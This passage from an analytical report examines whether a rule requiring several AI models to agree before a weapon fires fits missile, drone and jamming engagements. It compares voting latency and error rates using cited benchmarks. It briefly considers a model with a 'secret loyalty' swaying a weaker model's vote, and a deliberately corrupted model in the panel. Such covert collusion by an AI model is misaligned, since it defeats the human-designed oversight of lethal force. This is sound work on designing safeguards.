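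Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave a similar figure a few months earlier, saying that a destroyer captain facing a missile at about Mach 5 has "about nine to 15 seconds" to decide to shoot it down.

Cooper and Robertson may have been describing different things. Cooper spoke of the time a captain has, which is a time budget. Robertson's figure sounds more like the time the crew took, which is closer to decision latency. Stancy, in *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, reported Robertson's remark from the same briefing but introduced it as the time sailors had to decide, so it is unclear from the press reports which he meant. If Robertson meant the time the crew took, the budget in the successful engagements was at least that long, and nobody outside the Navy knows how much time was left over.

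On either reading, there is little time for a vote that starts after the crew has finished. A vote that ran while the crew was clearing the deck might add no delay, since the ship would be waiting anyway. The testimony comes from ships that survived, so it shows that nine seconds can be enough for a trained crew with a working radar, but not how short the time would have to be for a defence to fail.

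Last-ditch guns have even less time. The War Zone reports that another destroyer used its Phalanx, an automatic cannon, against a Houthi cruise missile a mile away. A subsonic missile covers a mile in about 6 s, and the gun needs some of that time to hit it. If the rule applied to Phalanx, the models would realistically have to finish voting before the missile came within the gun's range.

### Ballistic missile defence on land

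Missiles aimed at cities and bases spend longer in the air. One fired from Yemen or Iran can reach Israel within 10 minutes, according to Daily Alert's *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System*. But the soldiers who operate Arrow 3, the interceptor Israel uses at the highest altitudes, have seconds to decide whether to launch.

Most of the missile's flight is spent working out where it will land and waiting until an interceptor can reach it. Crews need a predicted impact point before they can decide whether to shoot. David Shank, a retired US Army colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, told The War Zone in *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that crews let a missile land if it is going to hit empty desert. Having the models vote before the impact point is known would save time, but the missile might not threaten anything.

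Bertuccelli (2004) estimated how long each step of a Patriot engagement takes in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Radars and other sensors need about 20 s to detect a launch and pass on the data, and the crew needs 10 to 60 s to confirm what the object is and where it will land. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 s. These steps take 50 to 100 s in total, while one Iraqi missile flies for three to four minutes and another for six to seven.

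The time available for a vote starts when a radar can track the missile, so subtracting the steps from the full flight time misleadingly suggests that minutes remain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) gives the range of Patriot's own radar only as over 100 km. A missile falling at an illustrative 1.5 km/s would cross 100 km in 67 s, and 150 km in 100 s. The identification, the vote, the launch and the interceptor's flight probably all have to fit into a minute or two, unless a radar further forward supplies the track. Patriot's launcher can be ready in under 9 s, so readying it takes up only a small part of that time.

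In the US Army's judgement, a person can still decide within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past attacks on friendly aircraft, and that an operator makes the final decision to engage. Hawley had thought Patriot's missile engagements were too short for a person to take part directly. The Army's current practice suggests that several seconds are usually available. If the models voted while the operator was deciding, they would add delay only when they were slower than the operator.

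The clearest case of unused time is from March 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A UK government inquiry found that Patriot's operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The operators had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

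Patriot's designers had prepared crews for heavy missile attacks, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's largely automatic way of operating suited such attacks. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A time budget set for the heaviest raid would have been far too strict for nearly everything those batteries tracked.

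A defence that isn't expecting an attack can also do little with a few minutes of flight time. When Israeli jets over the Red Sea fired ballistic missiles at Qatar in September 2025, the missiles probably took a few minutes to arrive. RUSI's *Israeli fighter jets launched ballistic missiles from Red Sea in Qatar strike* (2025) quotes an analyst as saying that, even if Patriot batteries had detected the missiles, intercepting them would have been "dumb luck".

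### Drones and swarms

Long-range attack drones are slow. Those that Iran launched at Israel took several hours to arrive, while its ballistic missiles took about 10 minutes, according to Daily Alert. But the drones are hard to find and identify, which Shank attributes to the small radar echo of models like Iran's Shahed-136. He says that a radar will not detect a target of that size and speed if its operators aren't looking for one.

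In another example with illustrative figures, a radar detects a smaller drone at 3 km as it flies toward a base at 40 m/s. A gun whose shells travel at 0.8 km/s has to hit the drone at least 300 m away. Using the same formula as for the missile, the last useful shot is 67 s after detection. If all other steps take 10 s, the models would have 57 s to vote.

That much time is available only over open ground. If the same drone rises from behind trees 500 m away, the gun has to fire within 4.6 s, which is less than the other steps take. For a laser, the formula replaces the shell's flight time with the time the beam must stay on the drone to burn through an important part.

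A swarm makes the drones share the budget. Suppose 20 of them arrive together, and one gun needs 5 s to aim at each, fire and check the result. If every burst hits, the gun can begin engaging 12 drones before time runs out, and 8 get through. Now add a vote that takes 3 s:

- If the models judge all 20 drones at once before the first shot, the gun engages 11 and 9 get through.
- If they vote on each drone in turn while the gun waits, it engages 7 and 13 get through.

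The vote takes 3 s in both cases, but the total delay depends on how often the gun has to wait for it. A second gun would help in either case, but adding more guns would not help if the models could assess only one drone at a time and took longer on each drone than the guns did.

Identification can use up far more time than either. For *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired officers about these centers, the rooms where crews direct a ship's fighting. One officer said that a missile out of Yemen is obvious from its speed and origin, but drones behave like aeroplanes, which can be friendly or hostile. A former destroyer captain said that checking and rechecking tracks is hard with 15 aircraft in the sky and very hard when there are also missiles and drones. Crews' attention is also taken up by false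 radar returns that look like something approaching at 780 knots and then vanish.

The same captain said that the radar or its operators sometimes swap the tracks of a drone and a friendly jet flying on a similar bearing. Under a concurrence rule, if this happened between the vote and the launch, the models' approval to shoot the drone would transfer to the jet. A longer gap gives more chances for a swap, so a slow vote can go out of date as well as arrive too late. A system could cancel the approval whenever the track's height or speed jumped, but the models would then have to vote again.

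Ships in a group already have to agree over a shared data link on what each track is. During a raid, they have to do a lot of this coordination in very little time. The captain told Ziezulewicz that one participant can force an identity onto a track even if another disagrees. Navies have evidently accepted that agreement between ships sometimes needs an override.

### Jamming and decoys

Electronic warfare includes jamming an enemy's radars and radios, and misleading the radar in a missile's nose. Militaries seldom publish how fast their jammers react, but the shortest time budgets can be derived from the speed of radio waves.

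A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from 150 m further away returns one microsecond later. A ship's jammer can exploit this by recording the pulse from an incoming missile's radar and sending back a copy slightly late, so that the ship seems further away than it is. To shift the ship's apparent position by 150 m, the jammer has to send the copy one microsecond after the real echo. If the copy were a millisecond late, the false ship would appear 150 km behind the real one and the missile's radar would ignore it.

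A jammer can prepare its replies in advance if a radar's pulses arrive at regular intervals on one frequency, so radar designers vary the pulses. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and changes frequency after every ten, the jammer has 10 milliseconds to detect each new frequency and use it. A slower jammer would always reply on the previous frequency. The radar would change frequency 20 times during a 0.2 s vote, so even very fast models could not hold a useful vote before each reply.

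Choosing the jamming plan is a separate decision. A person or a system has to identify the radar, pick a technique that works against it, and divide the available power among several threats. An adaptive jammer, which changes its technique when the first one fails, also has to monitor the radar over many pulses to detect the failure. The plan remains useful until the radar changes how it operates. Planners can choose it hours before takeoff if they know the air defence network, but it has to be chosen within seconds if a missile is already on its way.

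The models could therefore vote on the plan, including the frequencies, area and duration, and leave each reply to software that stays within those limits. This would partly address the worry that plotters could use an exempt jammer to silence a government, because blocking a capital's broadcasts, unlike answering a missile's radar, does not require a decision within microseconds.

Decoys fall between jammers and interceptors. A ship can launch clouds of reflective strips, or a floating or hovering transmitter, to draw a missile away. The decoy has to be in place before the missile's radar locks onto the ship. Suppose that happens at 10 km and the decoy takes 5 s to deploy (both figures are invented). The ship in the main example then has to launch the decoy within 13.5 s of detection, which is 12 s before the last useful interceptor launch. If the other steps again take 10 s, that leaves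 the models only 3.5 s.

However, launching a decoy by mistake does much less harm than launching a missile. The Ship Self-Defense System's designers were willing to accept a rate of false decoy launches 100 times the rate they accepted for missiles in normal automatic engagements. Ousborne adds that a crew can launch decoys when a hostile radar starts to target the ship, but hold back its missiles until the enemy fires, because missiles can't be recalled. The case for skipping the vote is therefore stronger for decoys than for interceptors, because of both the time available and the harm a mistake would do.

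Exempting decoys would also make a slow vote on interceptors less dangerous. In one case, Prengaman and colleagues assume that a decoy diverts a missile 60% of the time. In the earlier example, this would cut the missile's chance of hitting from 9% to 3.6% with two shots, and from 30% to 12% with one. If the vote came too late for any shot, the chance would be 40% instead of 100%.

### Time budgets compared

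The calculations allow 10 s for all steps other than the vote, so doing those steps faster would leave more time for the models.

| Setting | Time available | What remains for a vote | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile, detected at 25.7 km | 25.7 s to the last useful launch | 7.4 s with two shots, 15.7 s with one | Illustrative calculation |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile, detected at 18.5 km | 15.6 s | 5.6 s with one shot | Range and speed from Prengaman and colleagues |
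| Subsonic sea-skimming missile, detected at 25.7 km | 82 s | 67 s with two shots, 72 s with one | Illustrative calculation |
| Mach 8 missile, detected at 30 km | 8 s | None, unless the other steps take less than 8 s | Range and speed from Stokes |
| Ballistic missile fired at a ship | 9 to 20 s from start to finish | An unknown part of that | USS Carney's captain, in Nieberg |
| Ballistic missile fired at a target on land | About 3 to 10 minutes of flight | Seconds for Arrow 3; for Patriot, part of a minute or two | Daily Alert, Bertuccelli and an illustrative calculation |
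| One small drone over open ground | 67 s | 57 s | Illustrative calculation |
| Twenty small drones against one gun | 67 s for all of them | 3 s for each in turn cuts the drones engaged from 12 to 7 | Illustrative calculation |
| Small drone appearing at 500 m | 4.6 s | None | Illustrative calculation |
| Decoy against a supersonic missile | 13.5 s | 3.5 s | Illustrative calculation |
| Jammer's reply to a radar pulse | Microseconds to milliseconds | None | Speed of radio waves and an illustrative radar |
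| Choice of a jamming plan | Seconds to hours | Depends on the threat and on how much planners know beforehand | Reasoning from how radars and jammers work |

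## How long several models take to agree

Five things can delay a vote between models. The models may have to wait for evidence, and the network takes time to carry data to them and votes back. Each model needs time to compute its answer (inference), and software then needs time to count the votes. If the models discuss their answers and vote again, most of this delay repeats in every round.

Counting the votes usually takes the least time, because a computer can compare three yes-or-no votes in well under a millisecond. Network delay depends on where the models run. It is tiny between computers on the same ship. If the models run in a distant data centre that the ship reaches through a geostationary satellite, the question and the answer each travel about 36,000 km up and the same distance down, which adds nearly half a second.

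### Waiting for the slowest model

A unanimous decision takes as long as the slowest model, while a quorum of *k* takes only as long as the *k*-th fastest approval. Suppose three models each take 1 s on average, with independent, exponentially distributed response times. If a model hasn't answered yet, its chance of answering in the next instant then doesn't depend on how long it has been running.

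With three models running, the first answer arrives after 1/3 s on average. Two models are then left, so the second answer takes another 1/2 s, and the last takes another 1 s. If all three approve, a two-of-three quorum takes 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 s on average, and unanimity takes 1.83 s. For *n* models that each average *m* seconds, the average wait for a quorum of *k* is:

*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

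The system could also run the models one at a time, in which case their three response times add up to 3 s.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Wait exceeded once in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1 s | 4.6 s |
| Two of three, asked at once | 0.83 s | 2.8 s |
| All three, asked at once | 1.83 s | 5.7 s |
| All three, asked in turn | 3 s | 8.4 s |

The two-of-three quorum is faster than a single model because one slow answer doesn't delay it. But if one model disagrees, the quorum needs both of the others, and the average wait rises to 1.5 s.

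Models from different developers will rarely be equally fast, and when the decision must be unanimous, the slowest model largely determines how long it takes. If two models average 0.3 s and the third averages 3 s, unanimity takes 3.05 s on average and a two-of-three quorum takes 0.41 s.

Real response times vary less than the exponential distribution assumes, because every model needs some minimum time to answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the same small task to several language models at once and takes the majority's answer. The paper reports that the delay equals the response time of the slowest sample plus less than 100 ms of overhead. Five samples in parallel took about 47% longer than one, whereas the exponential distribution predicts 128% longer.

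The researchers work for Lyzr, a company that builds AI agents, and tested the system on office work such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. In about 11% of tasks, the first five answers differed too much and the system requested more, up to 13 in total. Those tasks needed at least one more batch, so the 47% understates the delay in contested cases. A concurrence rule would need a firm limit on extra requests, because contested cases may also be the urgent ones.

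### Deadlines and shared delays

As in the missile example, the important measure is how often the votes arrive before the deadline. Suppose each of three models meets the deadline with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all three are on time is *p*³, and the probability that at least two are is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is 99%, all three are on time 97.0% of the time and at least two are on time 99.97% of the time. A rule that requires all three votes therefore misses the deadline about 100 times as often as a rule that requires any two.

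The gap between unanimity and a two-of-three quorum grows in a raid. If 20 missiles arrive and the models vote separately on each, the chance that all 20 votes finish on time is 55% under unanimity and 99.4% under the quorum.

These figures would be wrong if the same fault delayed several models. If each model were still on time 99% of the time, but about half of its late answers came from a fault that delayed all three together, unanimity would meet the deadline 98.0% of the time. That is slightly more often than before, because late answers would more often fall in the same vote. The quorum would meet the deadline only 99.5% of the time, failing about 51 times in 10,000 instead of 3. If every delay were shared, both rules would meet the deadline 99% of the time.

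Three models on one ship could easily share a data link, a power supply or a cooling system, so one fault could delay all three. A large raid could also slow them all at once by giving each a queue of tracks to assess. An engineer who timed each model separately under light load would miss these shared delays. The navy would have to test all the models together under the load of a full raid to find out how often a quorum would be late.

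### Timings for general-purpose models

None of the published AI tests described here involved a military task. Most use maths problems, exam questions or office tasks, so they are better evidence of how delays combine than of how long a model would need to judge a radar track.

The gap between a quorum and unanimity can be much larger than the exponential example suggests. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, gave the same problems to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, three models from different developers. They recorded the fastest, median and slowest response in each round:

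| Problems | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

If all three models gave the same answer, a two-of-three quorum would have taken as long as the median response, and unanimity as long as the slowest. On school maths, those times were 4.4 s and 15.2 s. In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the ship would still have had time for a second shot under the quorum, but barely enough for one under unanimity.

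Removing the slowest model in advance would not have solved this, because it wasn't always the same one. On school maths, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%. Harder problems also slowed the whole panel. The fastest response took over four times as long on competition maths as on school maths, and the slowest took 24 times as long. If unclear radar tracks affected voting models in the same way, the models would slow down together, and a quorum would help less than calculated for independent models.

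Ruan and colleagues built a system called Aegean that stops waiting once enough models agree and cancels the remaining runs. They varied the number of models that had to agree, called the quorum, using five open-weight models on problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With a quorum of one, the system took 17 s but got almost nothing right. Quorums of three, four and five all reached about 43% accuracy, while the average time rose from 1,346 s for three to 1,695 s for five.

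On these problems, requiring unanimity instead of a majority took 26% longer and did not improve accuracy. This weakens the case for using unanimity to catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't affect the security argument for it.

Adding voters slowed agreement only modestly. Going from three copies of one model to seven raised the average time from 3.6 s to 4.8 s on school maths and from 6.9 s to 8.5 s on the exam questions. Because the test used a single model, it leaves out the larger differences in speed between models from different developers.

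Delays were worse under heavy load, which the researchers tested by running their five models on eight graphics processors and sending them up to one school maths problem per second. At that rate, a system that waited for every model in every round took between 126 s and 277 s per problem, depending on how many rounds it allowed, which was 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as Aegean took. Slow answers delayed the problems queued behind them, much as a slow vote on one missile would delay votes on the rest of a raid.

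### Stopping once the result is certain

A vote can also end early when the remaining answers can no longer change the result. With three voters and a quorum of two, two approvals or two refusals settle the result. *SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three image classifiers. The system counts votes in order of how much computing each classifier needs, starting with the one that needs least, and stops when one label has a majority or no label can get one. Each classifier can also answer from an intermediate layer. If the agreeing classifiers are confident enough at that stage, none of them has to finish its calculation.

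The system cut estimated latency by 71% on the easiest set of images, 56% on a harder set and 42% on the hardest, compared with an ensemble that always runs to the end. The savings were smaller on harder images because the system used the third classifier and the deeper layers more often. Accuracy fell by less than a point on the easiest set and by about three points on the second, but rose by about one point on the hardest.

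The researchers estimated latency from the number of arithmetic operations rather than measuring it directly. The figures also combine savings from early voting with savings from stopping early inside each network, so a rule that only stopped the vote count early would save less.

For classifiers this small, the saving from stopping early may hardly matter in a weapon. On the two easier sets, the slowest classifier in the full ensemble needed about 694 million multiply-add operations per image. A processor doing a trillion of these per second would finish in about 0.7 ms, so the network and the sensors would account for nearly all the delay. Stopping early matters far more with large language models, whose answers can take seconds.

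### Further rounds of discussion

Models can also exchange their reasoning and vote again. In the simplest case, *r* rounds take *r* times as long as one. For the three models that averaged 1 s each, three rounds under a unanimity rule would take 5.5 s.

An extra round can help because early agreement is sometimes accidental. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which two of three models first answer 17 to a maths problem, then see the third model's reasoning and switch to the correct answer, 13. Aegean therefore normally requires an answer to keep its support for two rounds in a row. On school maths, accuracy was 85% with a one-round requirement and about 98% with two. Requiring three or four rounds did not improve accuracy further, but the average time rose from 4.8 s with one round to 9.7 s with four.

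The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 school maths problems and 200 exam questions. It compared a single majority vote, a fixed five-round debate, and an adaptive debate that could stop at any point up to the eighth round.

| Method | School maths: time | School maths: accuracy | Exam questions: time | Exam questions: accuracy |
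|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 10.0 s | 99.0% | 12.0 s | 94.4% |
| Five rounds | 42.2 s | 99.0% | 52.5 s | 93.8% |
| Adaptive debate | 12.1 s | 97.0% | 116.1 s | 94.2% |

Debate made the decision slower, and the differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. However, the single vote was already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement.

In the adaptive version, a judge model scores how closely the answers agree, from 0 to 1, after each round. The system calculates how probable that score would be if the models had settled on a correct answer, and how probable it would be if they had not. It adds the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities to a running total and stops when the total rises above +2.94 or falls below −2.94, limits that Morandi derived from a target error rate of 5%.

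Adaptive debate worked on school maths, where the judge's scores averaged 0.85 when the final answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. The debate stopped after one round on 98% of problems. On the exam questions, the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.93 and 0.95 respectively. The total stayed between the limits, and 99.5% of the debates ran for all eight rounds. Adaptive debate was therefore over three times as fast as the fixed debate on school maths, but less than half as fast on the exam questions.

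A military that used such a method would need to know beforehand that agreement was informative about its own targets. If it wasn't, the method would usually take its maximum time. Even when the method worked, the extra call to the judge made it about 2 s slower than a single vote.

Discussion also makes the votes less independent. In another test by Ruan and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of its 100 answers to exam questions after seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one. Llama became much more accurate because DeepSeek-R1 was usually right. But if the stronger model had a secret loyalty, it could use the discussion to win the weaker model's vote. For a fast engagement, a single round of separate votes looks better for both speed and security.

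### When the situation changes before the answer arrives

A slow answer can go out of date before it takes effect, but most accuracy tests treat the question as fixed while the model works on it. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) is a test that counts outdated answers as errors.

The test has eight scripted scenarios, two each from software debugging, a factory assembly station, a customer-support call and voice control of a presentation. Each scenario has 60 steps. At every step, the model receives the new information, the full history and the rules, and answers six or seven multiple-choice questions. Software combines up to five of the answers into one decision, which stays in force until a newer one replaces it. In one scenario, the system must stop recording a phone call while the customer reads out card details, and if the model answers late, the recorder captures some of those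 details.

The main measure is in-force accuracy, the share of time that the decision in force is correct. Suppose a scenario lasts 120 s, the correct decision changes 22 times, and a model is always right but takes 1 s to answer. No correct decision is in force for the first second, or for 1 s after each change. That makes 23 s, so the model's in-force accuracy is 81%. A model that took 2 s to answer would have no correct decision in force for twice as much time, provided it still answered before the next change.

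Lin and Wang recorded the models' answers with 2 s between steps. They then recalculated the results for intervals from 0.5 s to 8 s and averaged them, giving equal weight to each doubling of the interval. GPT-6 Astra and Jev show the trade-off most clearly. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose OpenAI model, which the researchers ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is built to make quick decisions.

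| System | Median response time | Accuracy ignoring time | In-force accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Jev, with Astra correcting it | 0.23 s, then 2.35 s | Not applicable | 65.7% |

Astra gave the correct decision in 1,438 of 1,440 cases, but its decision in force was out of date 47.4% of the time. Jev's decision was rarely out of date, and Jev's losses came mostly from wrong answers, which were in force 35.1% of the time.

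Jev did better when the situation changed quickly, and Astra did better when it changed slowly. With a new step every second, Astra's in-force accuracy was 23% and Jev's was 57%. With 4 s between steps, Astra led by 75% to 61%, and with 8 s it reached 87.5% while Jev stayed at about 62%. A slow, accurate model would therefore be much better suited to defending against a drone that takes a minute to arrive than against a missile that has just crossed the horizon.

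In the hybrid, both models receive every step. Jev's answer takes effect first, and Astra's answer replaces it if no newer answer has arrived. The best combination used the same method with Perplexity Decider, another fast model, in place of Jev, and reached 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for Perplexity Decider alone.

The hybrid worked well only when it rejected outdated corrections. When the researchers let Astra's late answers overwrite Jev's newer ones, in-force accuracy with 1 s between steps fell to 47%, below the 57% Jev scored alone. In one scenario, with another OpenAI model as the slow partner, a correct command to play a video clip took effect, but a tenth of a second later an answer to the previous step paused the clip again. The wrong decision lasted about 2 s. A weapon system would also need to reject outdated answers, so that a late approval based on an old track could not override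 a newer refusal.

The researchers combined the models by replaying separate recordings. Two models running together might slow each other down, so the hybrid figures could be somewhat too high.

These results support using fast and slow models together, but they do not directly support a concurrence rule, because either model in the hybrid can set the decision alone. If both had to approve, the system would wait for Astra every time and lose most of Jev's speed. In designs that let a weapon act on the fast answer before the slow one arrives, some shots will be fired before the check is complete.

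In-force accuracy also suits lasting military decisions better than one-time actions. A "hostile" label on a track stays in force until something changes it, much like the command to the call recorder, but a correction 2 s after a launch can't recall most interceptors. Lin and Wang suggest a different kind of measure for one-time actions.

Engineers can sometimes make a general-purpose model faster by turning off its reasoning. This cut the median response time of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, from 2.13 s to 1.36 s. Its accuracy ignoring time fell from 96% to 82%, but its in-force accuracy rose from 52% to 55.5%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna responded 1.13 s faster without reasoning, but its accuracy ignoring time fell from 90% to 43.5% and its in-force accuracy fell from 45.5% to 31%.

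Some responses took far longer than the median. Out of 1,440 responses each, Astra's slowest took 7.5 s and Terra's took 10.7 s with reasoning on. Either delay would have prevented the ship from firing its second shot in the earlier missile example, where the models had 7.4 s to vote. Jev's slowest response took 0.92 s.

Part of the delay comes from where a model runs. The researchers reached OpenAI's models over the internet from a laptop, and estimated the part of each response time that was not explained by the length of the question and answer. For Astra, this was roughly 0.5 to 1.6 s. It includes network delay and any fixed work on the server, which the method can't separate. Without it, Astra's in-force accuracy with 2 s between steps would have risen from 52% to about 68%, ahead of Jev's 61%. A large model in a computer room on the ship might therefore be a more useful voter than the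 raw timings suggest.

### Models that choose among fixed options

Language models are slow partly because they write their answers piece by piece. A vote needs only "fire" or "hold", and several companies released models in 2026 that choose directly from a list of options. Lin and Wang timed Jev and a number of others:

| Model | Where it ran | Median response time | Accuracy ignoring time | In-force accuracy |
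|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya multilingual | One local graphics processor | 0.08 s | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Kev-4B | One local graphics processor | 0.22 s | 22.1% | 21.2% |
| Jev | Over the internet | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, in OpenAI's decision service | Over the internet | 0.34 s | 36.0% | 32.4% |
| Perplexity Decider | Over the internet | 0.38 s | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| Clef Flash, from Cloudflare | Over the internet | 0.44 s | 21.7% | 19.9% |
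| Kev-27B | One local graphics processor | 0.53 s | 72.6% | 62.2% |

Speed alone is of little use. Laya was the fastest but did no better than random guessing, which would get 0.6% of these decisions right. Choosing from a list doesn't guarantee speed, since the model GLiDE took 5.55 s.

Jev, Perplexity Decider and Kev-27B come from three different developers and could form a panel. If they voted in parallel at the speeds in the table, a unanimous decision would typically take a little over half a second and a two-of-three quorum about 0.4 s. These estimates are rough because the researchers recorded the models separately and Kev-27B took 0.9 s or more in about one case in 20. Even so, the vote would fit easily into every engagement in the earlier examples that left time for one.

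Accuracy is the main problem with this panel. Each of the three models decided wrongly in more than a quarter of cases. The test may be harder than a vote on a missile, where each model only has to approve or refuse a shot. In the test, a decision could require up to five answers, and one wrong answer made the whole decision wrong. But the test may also be easier, because the rules and evidence were given as clear text and nobody was trying to deceive the models.

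Kev-27B shows that a capable decision model can run without an outside link. Its half-second included all the processing, which ran on a single server-grade graphics processor that a ship has room for. A navy could run each developer's model on a separate processor aboard ship, which would remove the satellite delay and some of the faults that could slow all the models at once.

### Waiting for sensors to agree

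When inference takes only half a second, the wait for evidence can be much longer than the vote. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation of a small drone flying in from the sea at 6 m/s towards a site guarded by two drones and a ground vehicle. The site had a radar, a radio-signal detector, microphones and a camera. The simulation tests agreement among sensors and contains no voting AI models.

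Before the defence could respond, the radar and the radio detector had to report a drone within 3 s of each other. The camera then had to confirm it, also within 3 s. Finally, a supervisor had to authorise a mission, which sent one drone to intercept the intruder and the ground vehicle to observe it.

With no delay for the supervisor's decision, the defence took an average of 12.2 s over 20 runs to go from the first observation to a mission. It spent nearly all of that time waiting for the intruding drone to come within range of each sensor. The software step that combined the radar and radio reports took less than a millisecond. The microphones detected the drone first, but their evidence did not count towards the decision. The radio detector picked it up 6.8 s after the microphones did, the radar after 10.9 s, and the camera after 12.0 s. Once the last required sensor had detected the drone,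 the defence needed only about 0.15 s more.

As with unanimity among models, the slowest input set the total time, but here that input was a camera waiting for its target. Faster computers or a looser timing requirement would have helped little. When the researchers varied the permitted gap between radar and radio reports from 0.5 s to 4 s, the total stayed between 12.1 s and 12.2 s, because both sensors reported at least four times a second.

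The 12.2 s figure is a poor guide to the wait at a real site. The same process took 5.4 s when measured from the first radio detection, without the microphones. The simulated coast was also only 400 m across, and the drone flew 73 m during the wait. At a real site, the ranges of two sensors might differ by 2 km. A drone flying at 40 m/s would take 50 s to cover that distance, and a missile at 0.85 km/s would take 2.4 s. This wait comes before decision latency begins, but it still uses up the time budget.

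Borghoff and colleagues also tested how long the supervisor could take to authorise a mission. The defence launched a mission in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 s after the first confirmed threat, but in none of the 20 runs with a 20 s delay. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 s and each confirmation expired after 10 s, so approval had to arrive within about 18.5 s, while a confirmation was still valid.

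Expiry times on evidence stop a defence from firing at a place the target has already left. But they also set a second deadline for the vote, which may fall before the missile arrives. If sensor confirmations expire after 10 s and the models sometimes take 12 s to vote, the system will hold fire in those cases even when every model approves and an interceptor could still reach the target. Designers would have to allow for the slowest likely vote when setting the expiry time, but a longer expiry time means accepting shots based on older evidence.

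## Whether agreement prevents enough errors to justify the delay

Small decision models could probably finish a vote in about half a second, and most of the engagements in the earlier examples leave enough time for that. But even with a fast vote, any model that can stop a false shot can also stop a shot at a real missile. Whether requiring agreement is worthwhile depends on how many errors of each kind it prevents or causes, and on how much harm each kind does.

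### Three independent models

Suppose three models each have a 1% chance of approving a wrong shot and a 2% chance of refusing a right one, and that they err independently. If all three must approve before the ship fires, the chance that they approve a wrong shot is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that they approve a right shot is 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the ship wrongly holds fire on the other 5.9% of right shots.

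A two-of-three quorum makes the wrong decision only if at least two models err on the same shot. The earlier formula for at least two of three votes arriving on time also gives the probability of this, if *p* is now each model's chance of erring.

| Rule | Approves a wrong shot | Refuses a right shot |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
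| All three | 0.0001% | 5.9% |

The two-of-three quorum approves fewer wrong shots and blocks fewer right ones than a single model does. Requiring unanimity instead stops 297 more of every million wrong shots that the combat system proposes, but it also blocks about 57,600 more of every million right ones. If the system proposed equal numbers of each, a wrong shot would have to do nearly 200 times as much harm as a blocked right one for unanimity to be the better protection against mistakes. The best argument for unanimity is therefore its protection against corrupted models.

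Late votes cause more false holds when the timeout default is "hold". If each model also misses the deadline 1% of the time, the false hold rate rises to 8.7% under unanimity and 0.26% under the quorum. Even with no late votes, a unanimity rule would approve every shot against a 20-missile raid only 30% of the time, compared with 98% for the quorum.

### Shared faults and hard tracks

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the models err independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of each model's wrong approvals comes from a fault that misleads all three models, such as a bad sensor track. Each model still approves 1% of wrong shots, but all three approve the same 0.1%, and no voting rule can go below that. Unanimity would let through a thousand times as many wrong shots as before. The quorum would let through 0.12%, so unanimity would prevent only about a fifth of the wrong shots that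 the quorum allows. Adding more models with the same weakness would not lower the 0.1%.

Errors can also overlap without a shared fault, because some tracks are hard for every model. If no model ever approves 98% of wrong shots because they are so obviously wrong, and each model has an even chance of approving each of the other 2%, each model's average is still 1%. The quorum then also approves 1% of wrong shots, no better than one model, while unanimity approves 0.25%.

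How many errors agreement prevents depends on how often the models approve the same wrong shot, which each model's average error rate does not show. Measuring this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a panel approves fewer than 0.1% of wrong shots, testers would need about 3,000 realistic cases in which firing would be wrong, and the panel could not approve any of them. Showing that it approves fewer than one in a million would take about three million such cases.

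### Stricter voting among language models

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, studied groups of language models that answer only if enough of them agree. They measured accuracy (the share of all questions the group answers correctly), yield (the share it answers at all) and trust (the share of its given answers that are correct). They proved that requiring more agreement can never raise accuracy or yield, so any benefit has to come from trust.

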